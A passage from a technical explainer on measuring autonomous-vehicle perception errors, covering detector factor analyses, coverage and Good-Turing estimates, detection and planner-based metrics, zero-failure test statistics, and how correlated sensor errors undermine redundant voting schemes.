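For the comparison of pedestrian detectors mentioned earlier, Kuznietsov and colleagues started from a list of factors and measured how strongly each was related to errors. They tested three camera detectors (FCOS3D, MonoDIS and SpatialDETR) and three lidar detectors (Megvii, PointPillars and TransFusion-L) on the validation part of nuScenes, which has about 6,000 annotated moments from 150 scenes of 20 seconds each. For each pedestrian, they recorded distance, speed, posture, heading, size, occlusion and category (adult, child, worker or police officer). They also recorded the place, the time, whether it was raining, and weather data such as temperature, wind and visibility.

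The group used three kinds of analysis because each has a limitation. Kendall's tau runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether detection gets steadily better or worse as a factor increases. It can be close to zero for a pedestrian's heading even if a detector finds people seen from the front and back but misses them from the side. Mutual information can reveal such patterns but does not give their direction. Both measures cover only one factor at a time, so the group also trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict errors from all the factors together, and calculated how much each factor contributed to its predictions.

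| | Camera detectors | Lidar detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Main factors for missed pedestrians | Distance, apparent size, occlusion | Posture and speed, occlusion |
| Main factors for ghost pedestrians | Distance, apparent height | Length of the reported box |
| Share of reported pedestrians that were false | 27–31% | 12–29% |
| Influence of weather | Small | Small, but larger than for cameras, especially for ghosts |

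The three analyses gave different results for PointPillars. When each factor was considered alone, posture and speed were closely related to the pedestrians it missed. In the random forest, the length of the pedestrian's box mattered most, and posture and speed mattered little, possibly because a walking person's stride makes the box longer, so these factors partly carry the same information. The group warns that factors the forest ranks highly are not necessarily causes. A developer should therefore treat a high-ranking factor as a possible cause and test it by changing that factor alone.

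The weak influence of weather is unsurprising, because visibility never fell below 6.3 kilometres, rainfall never exceeded 3.4 millimetres per hour, and the temperature never fell below 21.7 °C. The weather data also stayed constant within each scene, so the 6,000 moments contain at most 150 separate weather observations. Posture could still matter for pedestrians even though Adee and colleagues rejected movement as a factor for vehicles, because the two studies examined different objects and detectors.

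### What coverage measures leave out

A coverage measure compares what a team has tested or recorded with what it should have. For ODD coverage, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, combine scenario categories, such as "another car cuts in", with tags, such as "truck nearby":

coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

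Here N is the number of recorded scenarios for one combination of tag and category, n is the number required, and the sum runs over all combinations. The group applied the formula, using 10 categories and 18 tags, to HighD, a dataset of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. With n = 10, coverage was 100%. With n = 100, the published counts give 96.6%, mainly because lane changes were rare in two of the categories.

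None of the 18 tags describes weather or light, so the 100% doesn't measure coverage of fog or darkness. A developer can add such tags, but the formula would still count "fog" and "night" separately, so it could reach 100% without any foggy nights.

De Gelder and colleagues also found that about 75% of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario category. They note that adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise the figure to 100%. Very broad categories, such as "driving on a motorway", can also raise it to 100% without capturing what the other vehicles do.

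An average score can hide a serious gap in coverage. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates tools that generate test scenarios on six equally weighted aspects, each from 0.1 to 1. A tool with the lowest mark for pedestrians and cyclists and full marks on the other five would still score 85 out of 100. The six aspects do not include weather or light.

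Coverage of combinations is stricter. Ten factors with five levels each, such as light, rainfall and distance, give the almost ten million combinations mentioned earlier (5¹⁰ = 9,765,625), and testing them all at one minute each would take more than 18 years. Covering every pair of levels takes far fewer tests. Any two factors have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of levels, and each test covers only one of them, so the team needs at least 25 tests. Ten factors need a few dozen, because 25 tests can cover all pairs for at most six factors with five levels.

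Such a set would include the earlier case of a stopped car in dense fog, which involves only two factors. It could easily miss a problem that needs three, such as a radar that detects a stopped car in fog unless the car is beside a guard rail. Ten factors have 15,000 combinations of three levels, and 25 tests can cover at most 3,000 of them, or 20%. The method also gives a common pair the same weight as a very rare one, and any condition outside the ten factors remains untested.

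A team can also measure coverage of the data space, meaning how well its data fill the range of situations the system will meet. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates the share of real use that falls into states with fewer than a required number of examples. Its data came from wearable motion sensors and hospital records, not driving. With finely divided states, about 95% of use fell into states with fewer than five examples. That figure depends heavily on how the states are divided, and merging them lowers it without adding any data. The hospital data contained only 275 admissions, so when they are sorted by detailed diagnosis, most groups have little chance of containing five examples.

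For images, a developer can divide the space of features that a network calculates into regions and check whether the test data include images in each one. But if the network calculates nearly the same features for a person with an umbrella as for a post, images of posts alone can make the region they share appear covered.

Neuron coverage was an attempt to apply code coverage to neural networks. Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed it in 2017 with the testing tool DeepXplore. It is the share of a network's neurons (units that each calculate one value) whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. A few varied photographs taken in sunshine can activate many neurons without showing a pedestrian at night. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that test sets built to raise neuron coverage exposed fewer defects and contained images that were less natural. As evidence of safety,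 the measure is now mainly of historical interest.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

All these measures need a list of conditions or a way of dividing up the data. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited partly to Alan Turing, uses the list to estimate how much is missing from it. Suppose a test fleet has logged 2,000 unusual events, sorted them into kinds, and found 40 kinds that occurred only once. The probability that the next event will be of a new kind is about

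f₁ / n = 40 / 2,000 = 2%

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n the number of events. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why this works. If the team removed one event from the log and compared it with the other 1,999, it would find a new kind in exactly 40 of the 2,000 possible cases. Each removed event stands in for the next one.

The 2% applies to logged events, not to kilometres or crashes. If the fleet logs one event every 50 kilometres, it should meet a new kind about every 2,500 kilometres. Many new kinds will be harmless, but a few could be deadly. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting states by their consequences, but nobody can weight a condition no one has seen.

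The estimate assumes that the events are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. A log from a dry summer in one city cannot support a claim about winter in another, and a software update can create new kinds of error. Dependence between events can also make the estimate far too low. If the logger saves three successive frames of every event and counts each frame as an event, no kind of event will appear only once, and the estimate will be zero. Pananjady and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the true chance of something new is at least 75%, but the estimate becomes arbitrarily small as successive samples repeat more often. They address this by ignoring nearby samples when checking whether a sample is new. A fleet operator could similarly compare each event only with events from other drives.

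The team must also settle its categories before counting. If it files "fog with a stopped car" and "fog with a cyclist" together under "fog", two kinds seen once each are counted as one kind seen twice, and the estimate falls even though road conditions are the same. The team has to log every kind of event, too. If the environment model misses a pedestrian completely, there may be no log entry, so the most dangerous kinds of event can be missing however long the log becomes.

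The estimate is also uncertain because of chance. If the 40 kinds vary like a count of independent rare events, the 95% range is roughly 27 to 53, or 1.4% to 2.6%. The general error bounds in *NOVA* (2026) are much looser, on the order of 1/√n. For 2,000 events that is about 2.2 percentage points, as large as the estimate itself. Estimates from small logs are even more uncertain. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with 15 observations and three kinds seen once. The estimate of 20% is close to the true value of 21%, but one more or one fewer kind seen once would have changed it by almost 7 percentage points.

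The estimate is most useful for tracking progress as the log grows. If the chance of a new kind falls from 2% after 2,000 events to 0.1% after 20,000, the list is filling up. If the chance falls only to 1.5%, the fleet faces a long tail of conditions that are each very rare but together common. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazards in such a tail before release may be too expensive. If the remaining risk is spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of event, finding and fixing 100 of them removes only 1% of that risk.

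## Measuring perception errors on roads and test tracks

After choosing the test conditions, a team must measure how often the environment model is wrong in them. It records drives, produces reference truth for the recordings, matches the objects the model reported to the real ones, and counts unmatched real objects as misses and unmatched reported objects as ghosts. The measured error rate depends on how the team carries out each step.

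### How reference truth is made

The most common method is manual labelling, in which people draw a three-dimensional box around every object in the recorded camera and lidar data. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) reports 1.4 million boxes for 5.5 hours of driving, or about 250,000 per hour, although the labellers marked only two moments per second. If each box took ten seconds, labelling an hour of driving would take about 700 hours. Software can reduce this effort by proposing boxes for people to correct.

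Such software can also process a recording forwards and backwards in time. In the van scene, it can find the pedestrian in full view in the middle of the road and trace them back to the first few lidar points beside the van. This gives an estimate of when the pedestrian became visible, which an investigator would need to test a claim such as Waymo's "immediately detected".

Labels based on the car's own recordings miss objects that its sensors never registered. Caesar's group labelled objects in nuScenes only if they had at least one lidar or radar point, and *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) confirms that scoring on the dataset excludes objects without one. If a pedestrian in a dark coat returns no lidar or radar signal, a detector is not penalised for missing them, and a camera detector that finds them is given a false positive.

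Hoss and colleagues compare this method with more independent ones:

| Source of reference truth | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the car's own data | Needs no extra equipment | Gives no independent check of the sensors or their mounting |
| Better sensors on the same car | Checks the original sensors | Objects hidden from the car stay hidden; many autonomous vehicles already carry the best sensors available |
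| Satellite positioning in each road user | Accurate to a few centimetres | Covers only equipped road users; buildings, trees and tunnels disturb the signal |
| Roadside sensors | Second point of view | Cover only certain places |
| Drones and helicopters | Few hidden objects | Treetops and bridges block the view |

Satellite positioning suits test tracks, where the view of the sky is usually clear and the team can fit every vehicle with a receiver. Pedestrians can carry a receiver in a backpack, but the backpack changes how they appear to the sensors under test.

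A test track also lets a team repeat a scene under controlled conditions. Berk and colleagues describe a method that measures how performance depends on factors such as rain and light, and combines the results with how common each condition is on the road:

miss rate = Σ Pr(condition) × miss rate in that condition

Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in dry weather, 1% in heavy rain and 10% in fog, and these conditions make up 95%, 4% and 1% of driving. Weighting each miss rate by its share of driving gives an overall rate of 0.235%. With this method, the team does not have to wait for fog on public roads, but it can include only conditions it already knows about and can measure. Artificial rain may also differ from real rain.

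### Errors in the reference

Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100,000 pedestrians, and the labellers have mistaken 100 posts for pedestrians. The detector correctly ignores the posts, but the evaluator counts them as missed pedestrians and obtains a miss rate of 0.11% instead of 0.01%. The evaluator can correct this by checking the 110 apparent misses. The opposite error, in which the labellers overlook the same half-hidden pedestrians as the detector, is harder to correct because the comparison shows no disagreement to check.

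Reference measurements taken from outside the car add alignment and timing errors. If a drone's clock differs from the car's by 50 milliseconds, a car approaching at 20 metres per second appears 1 metre from its true position. Hoss and colleagues point out that rare reference errors may not matter in a small research test, but become likely over the distances needed for a safety argument.

### Average precision and the nuScenes score

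On a test set, a detector's recall is the share of real objects that it finds, and its precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Average precision (AP) summarises the trade-off between the two across confidence thresholds as the area under the precision-recall curve.

On nuScenes, a report counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of a labelled object's centre on the ground. Caesar and colleagues calculate AP for distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, ignoring the parts of the curve where recall or precision is below 10%. The mean over these distances and ten object classes is the mean average precision (mAP) quoted earlier for fusion networks. Half of the nuScenes detection score (NDS) comes from mAP and half from five kinds of error in the matched objects:

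NDS = (5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))) / 10

The five errors concern position (in metres), size, orientation (in radians), speed (in metres per second) and attributes, such as whether a person is sitting or standing. The results of two detectors from 2019 show how much these averages can hide:

| | PointPillars (lidar) | MonoDIS (camera) |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 30.5% | 30.4% |
| AP for cars | 68.4% | 47.8% |
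| AP for pedestrians | 59.7% | 37.0% |
| AP for bicycles | 1.1% | 24.5% |
| Average speed error | 0.32 m/s | 1.55 m/s |
| NDS | 45.3% | 38.4% |

Detectors have improved greatly since then, but researchers still use the same formulas. PointPillars had a higher NDS than MonoDIS, yet it was almost useless for detecting bicycles. The NDS formula also caps each error at 1, so MonoDIS would have received the same score even if its average speed error had been 10 metres per second.

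An average can also hide dangerous misses within a single class. If a detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, its recall is 99% whether those 100 people were standing far from the road or stepping in front of the car. The average also doesn't apply directly to ordinary driving, because Caesar's group hand-picked interesting scenes, such as those with dense traffic or jaywalkers.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

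Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, measure how much a detector's errors change the car's planned path. They trained a neural network as a planner on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. From a map and the object lists of the past two seconds, it calculates how likely the car is to be in each 0.3-metre cell of a grid at several moments over about the next four seconds. The evaluator runs the planner once with the labelled objects and once with the detector's objects, and compares the results for each moment:

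D = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

Here P is the probability of a cell given the labelled objects, Q is its probability given the detected objects, and the sum runs over all cells. The planning KL-divergence (PKL) is the sum of D over all the moments, and it is zero for a perfect detector.

In a simplified van scene, the planner can only stop or drive on. With the pedestrian in the object list, it gives a probability of 90% to stopping and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses the pedestrian and these probabilities swap, D is 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car in a side street and the probabilities change only to 88% and 12%, D is 0.002.

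Philion and colleagues added artificial errors to the labels, including shifted positions, missing objects and ghosts. Both PKL and NDS became worse as the errors increased. The group then removed five vehicles from each scene. NDS hardly depended on which vehicles were missing, but PKL became worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast.

In a survey, online workers viewed two sets of errors in the same scene and chose the more dangerous one. They gave 730 responses on 75 scenes, and 79% of the responses agreed with PKL rather than NDS. However, the group had chosen scenes on which the two measures disagreed, so 79% is not a general success rate. Some comments also suggested that workers had misunderstood the task.

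The main objection to PKL is that it depends on one planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another planner-based measure, acknowledges that a different planner can give different results for the same detector. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same planner, and someone has to verify that planner first. If Philion's planner had learned to brake only when the car in front brakes, missing a pedestrian would barely change its path, and the PKL score would wrongly suggest that the miss was harmless. PKL can give the same score to an unnecessary stop and a failure to stop. A ghost that raised the probability of stopping from 10% to 90% would also give a D of 1.76.

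Formal rules for safe driving can replace the planner. Hoss and colleagues describe a proposal by Salay and colleagues that uses such rules to determine which actions are safe given the reference and which are safe given the environment model. Perception has made a potentially dangerous error if an action is safe given the model but not given the reference. For example, driving on at 50 km/h appears safe if the pedestrian is missing from the model. A ghost usually only makes fewer actions appear safe, so this test does not detect needless braking.

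Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, avoid using a planner by calculating how hard the car would have to brake. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2(R − v·t))

where v is the speed at which the car approaches the object, R is the distance, and t is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. For the pedestrian 15 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, this gives 8.9 metres per second squared. If the detector still misses the pedestrian at 10 metres, the required deceleration exceeds the group's limit of 10, which represents emergency braking on a good surface.

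For a missed object, the group records the highest deceleration required while the miss lasts. For a ghost, it multiplies the average deceleration by the ghost's duration, which gives the total speed the car would lose. As a third measure, it estimates how sharply the car would have to steer to avoid the object.

In tests of three detection systems on the public datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the group's thresholds for critical errors. That share depends heavily on how the group decides whether a collision is possible. Its standard check allows for moderate acceleration, braking and swerving over the next five seconds but ignores lanes. With this check, 2,946 missed objects on nuScenes were critical, compared with only 47 under a narrower check that predicts a single path for each vehicle.

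The standard check overstates the danger because about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the autonomous vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. But the narrower check can overlook a collision that a later manoeuvre would cause, so neither check reliably counts dangerous errors. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors to examine more closely, not for certifying safety.

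Other recent measures change what counts as a good detection. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks whether the reported box fully covers the real object from the car's point of view, and compares the results with collision rates in simulation. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) measures the distance between corners instead of centres, because a lorry's nearest corner determines how much room the car has. It also leaves out hidden objects, so an evaluator would have to check that it still counts a pedestrian partly visible beside a van. *EPSM* (2025) combines object and lane errors into one safety score but cautions that the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

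### Counting errors over time

A detector that misses pedestrians in 1% of frames can be harmless or deadly, depending on how those misses are distributed. At ten frames per second, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres during ten missed frames. As in the earlier calculation for five frames, the probability of missing a pedestrian in ten given frames in a row depends on how long the cause of a miss lasts:

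| Relation between successive misses | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ |
| Each miss leads to another with a probability of 90% | 0.01 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.4% |
| The cause almost always persists, such as a coat that matches the wall behind it | Nearly 1% |

Recall is 99% in all three cases, so an evaluator has to follow each object through the recording and measure how long the errors last. Caesar and colleagues propose recording how long a system takes to first detect an object and the longest gap in detection. In their tests, a tracker based on MonoDIS lost objects most often but had the shortest gaps. Hoss and colleagues describe a measure that counts an object as "mostly tracked" if the system tracks it for more than 80% of its time in view. A pedestrian in view for eight seconds would qualify even if the system lost them during the last second before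 a collision.

Perception errors in tests can last many seconds. In one recording, Kaul and colleagues found that for about 16 seconds, a BEVFusion network produced no detection matching a real car almost directly ahead. In another, the tracker AB3DMOT reported a ghost (an object that wasn't there) ahead of the car for 19 seconds. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer ghost cars than the detector CenterPoint (36,239 compared with 40,172), but its ghosts would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking in total because they lasted longer.

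These durations depend on the matching rule. With the 2-metre limit that Kaul's group used, a long miss can be a persistent position error, so an evaluator should check which it was.

Labeling only twice per second can also miss short errors. A 0.4-second gap can fall between two labels, yet an extra delay of that length caused a collision in the van scene. In a preliminary analysis, Caesar and colleagues found that software could reliably estimate object positions between labels 10 or 20 times per second. But if a pedestrian first appeared before the first label, these estimates do not establish when.

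The number of frames is also a poor measure of how much evidence a test provides. If the system misses five pedestrians across a total of 200 frames, the team has observed five failures, not 200 independent ones.

### Estimating error rates without reference truth

Because reference truth takes so much work to produce, Berk and colleagues developed a way to estimate each sensor's error rates from how often redundant sensors agree. They divide the recording into short time windows and note which sensors report an object in a given area. Whether an object is really there is a hidden variable in their model, since nobody observes it.

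If the sensors' errors are independent, the probability of a pattern of reports is

Pr(pattern) = p × Π aᵢ + (1 − p) × Π bᵢ

Here p is the probability that an object is present. If sensor i reports an object, aᵢ is its probability of detection (POD) and bᵢ is its probability of false alarm (PFA). If it reports nothing, aᵢ and bᵢ are 1 − POD and 1 − PFA. Π means multiplying the values for all sensors. A program searches for the values of p, POD and PFA that best fit the observed patterns. Berk and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each.

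Suppose three sensors each have a POD of 90% and a PFA of 1%, and an object is present in 2,000 of 10,000 windows. The expected counts, rounded to whole numbers, are:

| Sensors reporting an object | Object present | No object | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,458 | 0 | 1,458 |
| Two | 486 | 2 | 488 |
| One | 54 | 235 | 289 |
| None | 2 | 7,762 | 7,764 |

Without reference truth, the team knows only how many reports there were and which sensors made them. But when the second and third sensors both report an object, it is almost certainly real. This happens in about 1,621 windows, and the first sensor also reports the object in 1,458 of them, or 90%, which matches its POD.

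Three sensors are just enough for this calculation. The model has seven unknowns (p, three PODs and three PFAs), and the eight possible patterns provide seven independent frequencies, because the eight frequencies must add up to 100%. Describing dependence between the sensors adds unknowns, so the team then needs further assumptions or more sensors. Five sensors, for example, provide 31 independent frequencies.

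Berk and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known error rates. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) then tested it on real recordings from five sensors with overlapping fields of view. The test used a basic association method to match the objects the sensors detected, and compared the estimates with reference values from a high-resolution lidar and human labels. The estimates were of the same order of magnitude as the reference values but did not match them exactly. They could be useful for roughly comparing sensors, but they are weak evidence that a sensor meets a precise limit.

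In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to object data from the Waymo dataset. They first converted each object list into a representation that records only whether an object is present in an area. Some estimates were close, but the results were not robust to changes in the method's parameters.

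The conversion may be one source of this instability. Large areas can cause two pedestrians to count as one object, and small areas can make two sensors appear to disagree about whether an object exists when there is only a slight position error. Sensitivity to parameters is a serious problem for this method because a team has no reference truth for checking which settings give the right answer.

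The method can also fail badly if its assumption about dependence is wrong. Suppose that in 20 of the 2,000 windows with an object, a shared cause such as thick spray hides the object from all three sensors, so these windows look exactly like an empty road. A model that assumes independence would estimate the share of windows with an object at 19.8% instead of 20%, and would still estimate each sensor's POD at 90%.

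From this, the team would calculate that all three sensors miss a real object with a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. The true figure is 1.1% (the 20 hidden objects plus about 2 chance misses, out of 2,000), eleven times as high. The wrong model fits the data almost perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the mistake. Adding a parameter for dependence helps only if it describes the shared failures correctly.

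If spray makes two sensors report the same ghost object, the model may treat it as real and count the third sensor's correct result as a miss. Similarly, if only the radar detects a stopped car in fog, a simple majority vote wrongly counts the detection as a ghost.

A team can look for shared misses by checking a random sample of the windows in which no sensor reported anything. In the spray example, about 22 of 7,784 such windows contain an object, so a sample of 1,000 would include about three of those 22. The check needs an independent reference, such as a roadside camera close enough to see through the spray, because people who label the car's own data may miss the same objects. If shared misses were a thousand times rarer, the team would need to check about a million windows to find three.

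## How much testing is needed and what redundant sensors save

A team that drives 1,000 hours without a dangerous perception error may simply have been lucky. It can use statistics to calculate how many hours without such an error would make luck an unlikely explanation. For strict safety targets, that is more hours than any company can drive before release. Redundant sensors could cut the number by a factor of a million, but only if they almost never fail together.

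### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, where a trial can be an hour, a kilometre or a half-second window. If the trials are independent, the system gets through N of them without a failure with a probability of (1 − p)ᴺ. The team chooses N so that a system with this failure probability would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 0.05

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

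The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The team therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. For 99.99% confidence, the team needs 9.2/p trials.

A test that allows one failure needs 4.7/p trials in total, where p is the permitted failure rate, and one that allows two needs 6.3/p. The team has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. If it plans 3/p trials with no failures allowed, observes one and then extends the test to 4.7/p, a system exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. The 3/p test also rejects many systems that are better than the limit. A system with half the permitted failure rate completes it without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate does so 74% of the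 time.

A system that passes a test at 95% confidence can have much less than a 95% probability of being safe, though people often confuse the two. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) shows how large the difference can be. If only 20% of the systems that companies test meet the safety target, and a system that meets it passes half the time, nearly 30% of the systems that pass don't meet the target.

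The group prefers a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a probability distribution for the unknown error rate and updates it with the test results. This gives the probability that the system meets the target, but the result depends on the starting distribution. The distribution the group chose to represent ignorance requires 1.9/p trials without a failure, while another common choice requires 3/p, as in the rule above.

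Both calculations require test conditions to match real use. For a region with snow 5% of the time, the group assigns 5% of the test hours to snow. The results also apply only to the software tested, so after an update that could change the error rate, the team would have to start again or show that the old results still apply.

### Miles, hours and labelled frames

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, applied such statistics to road tests. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, it used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

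Measuring the death rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, a fleet has to record about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. A contributor to a system safety mailing list asks in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* why the fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but most cars in a fleet that large would already be in use by customers, so the evidence would arrive after release, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before then.

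Berk and colleagues calculate that demonstrating their hypothetical target of 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour would take about 2 billion hours of driving without a fatal accident. A thousand cars driving day and night would need almost 230 years to cover that. For the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷, the same method gives 19 million hours, or a little over two years for those thousand cars. So whether direct testing is feasible depends heavily on the target, although few developers could keep their software unchanged for two years.

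Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, converted the distance into camera frames that people would have to label. They started from German road deaths in 2019 and multiplied the factors in this table:

| Factor | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident caused by a human driver | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
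| Zero-failure factor | 3.0 (95% confidence) | 9.2 (99.99%) |
| How much safer than human drivers | 10 times | 100 times |
| Share of the permitted risk left for perception | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| **Frames needed** | **1.5 trillion** | **23,000 trillion** |

At German wages, labelling the frames would cost €1.16 trillion in the best case, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that they chose several of the factors without deeper justification. If society accepted the human level of safety, the best case would fall to 150 billion frames. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce it by roughly another factor of 100, to 1.5 billion. Software can label frames more cheaply than people, but it would need to make far fewer serious errors than the system under test.

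### Voting among three sensors

Berk and colleagues call this problem the "approval trap" and propose avoiding it by testing each sensor separately. Their calculation assumes late fusion with k-out-of-n voting, which adds an object to the model only if at least k of n sensors report it. With three sensors and k = 2, a ghost enters the model only if at least two sensors report it, and a real object is missing only if at least two sensors miss it.

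If each sensor makes an error with probability q in a half-second window, and the errors are independent, the vote fails with a probability of

3q²(1 − q) + q³ ≈ 3q²

The factor of 3 counts the pairs of sensors that can fail. A target of 10⁻⁹ errors per hour allows an error probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ per window, as calculated earlier. Solving for q gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, and multiplying by the 7,200 windows in an hour gives about 1.5 × 10⁻³ errors per hour. Each sensor may therefore make one lasting error about every 650 hours. Showing this takes on the order of 1,000 hours of testing, instead of 2 billion.

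The choice of k matters because it determines which errors the vote removes. For the same target and independent errors, the requirements for each sensor are:

| Rule | Permitted missed objects per hour | Permitted ghosts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-3 | 0.37 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2-out-of-3 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 3-out-of-3 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.37 |

If the system accepts an object when any one of the three sensors reports it, each sensor may miss objects often, but the system also accepts a ghost object from any sensor. If all three sensors have to agree, the system loses a real object whenever one of them misses it. Only the majority rule, which requires two sensors to agree, relaxes the limits on both misses and ghosts for each sensor.

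Whether the method applies depends on the fusion design. Gottschalk and colleagues note that a single network that processes all sensors together must be tested directly, because it has no separate detections to vote on. The shortcut therefore does not work for feature-level fusion. Berk and colleagues also leave out errors caused by the fusion itself, except where these show up as a sensor's missed detection or ghost. In their 2017 paper, they expect modern fusion to outperform simple voting, which would make the estimate cautious, but a developer would have to show this for the fusion program in the car.

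All three sensors also have to be working. Suppose darkness or dirt disables one sensor 20% of the time, and the rule still requires two reports. During that time, the vehicle misses an object if either remaining sensor misses it. Even if each sensor misses only one object every 650 hours, the vehicle would miss about 6 × 10⁻⁴ objects per hour, averaged over all driving hours, which is 600,000 times the target. Accepting a single report while a sensor is disabled would cause the same problem with ghosts.

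### How correlation changes the requirement

The 1,000 hours also depend on the sensors failing independently. The error correlation, written ρ, measures how far they depart from this. For two sensors with the same error probability q,

ρ = (c − q) / (1 − q)

where c is the probability that the second sensor fails when the first has failed. If the sensors are independent, c equals q and ρ is 0. If they always fail together, ρ is 1. For rare errors, ρ is almost equal to c, so a correlation of 0.01 means that about one failure in a hundred of the first sensor coincides with a failure of the second. This sounds harmless, but independent sensors with a q of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ would fail together only once in 4.6 million failures.

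Berk and colleagues include correlation through the beta-binomial model. It treats every window as having its own error probability, which applies to all the sensors. In most windows this probability is close to zero, but in a few it is high, and ρ determines how unequal the windows are. The probability that exactly k of n sensors fail is

Pr(k) = C(n, k) · B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

with a = q(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − q)(1 − ρ)/ρ. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sensors out of n, and B is the beta function, a standard function in statistics. When q is much smaller than ρ, the probability that at least two of three sensors fail simplifies to

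q × (3ρ − 4ρ² / (1 + ρ))

For ρ = 0.01, the factor after q is 0.0296. To keep the vote at 10⁻⁹ errors per hour, each sensor may therefore make only 10⁻⁹ / 0.0296 = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ errors per hour. Applying the full model to other correlations, with the Bayesian factor of 1.9 for the test hours, gives:

| Error correlation | Permitted errors per sensor and hour | Failure-free test hours per sensor |
|---|---|---|
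| 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1,200 |
| 0.000001 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 580,000 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 57 million |
| 0.1 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 510 million |
| 0.4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 billion |
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.9 billion |

At a correlation of 0.01, redundancy still shortens the test by a factor of more than 30, but the remaining 57 million hours would take a thousand cars 6.5 years of continuous driving. A developer who assumed independence might test each sensor to an error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³ and release the vehicle. If the true correlation were 0.01, the vote would then have an error rate of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is one error every 22,000 hours instead of one every billion.

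Berk and colleagues caution that the model cannot represent some extreme kinds of dependence, but for three sensors the choice of model makes little difference. At ρ = 0.01, the limit is 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour if joint failures always involve exactly two sensors. If they always involve all three, the vote fails less often for the same pairwise correlation, so the limit is higher, at 10⁻⁷ per hour. All other patterns give limits between these two, and even 10⁻⁷ per hour is 15,000 times stricter than the limit for independent sensors.

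Sensor failures can be correlated even if one sensor's failure doesn't influence another's. Suppose two sensors each miss an object in 0.001% of windows in clear weather and 10% in fog, fog makes up 1% of driving, and the misses are independent within each kind of weather. A miss by the first sensor almost certainly means there is fog, so the second misses the object with a probability of about 10%, and the overall correlation is about 0.1. A developer can remove this part of the correlation by setting separate requirements for clear weather and fog. But the fog requirement becomes very hard to meet, since a two-out-of-three vote among such sensors would miss an object in nearly 3% of foggy windows.

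### Proving that the correlation is low

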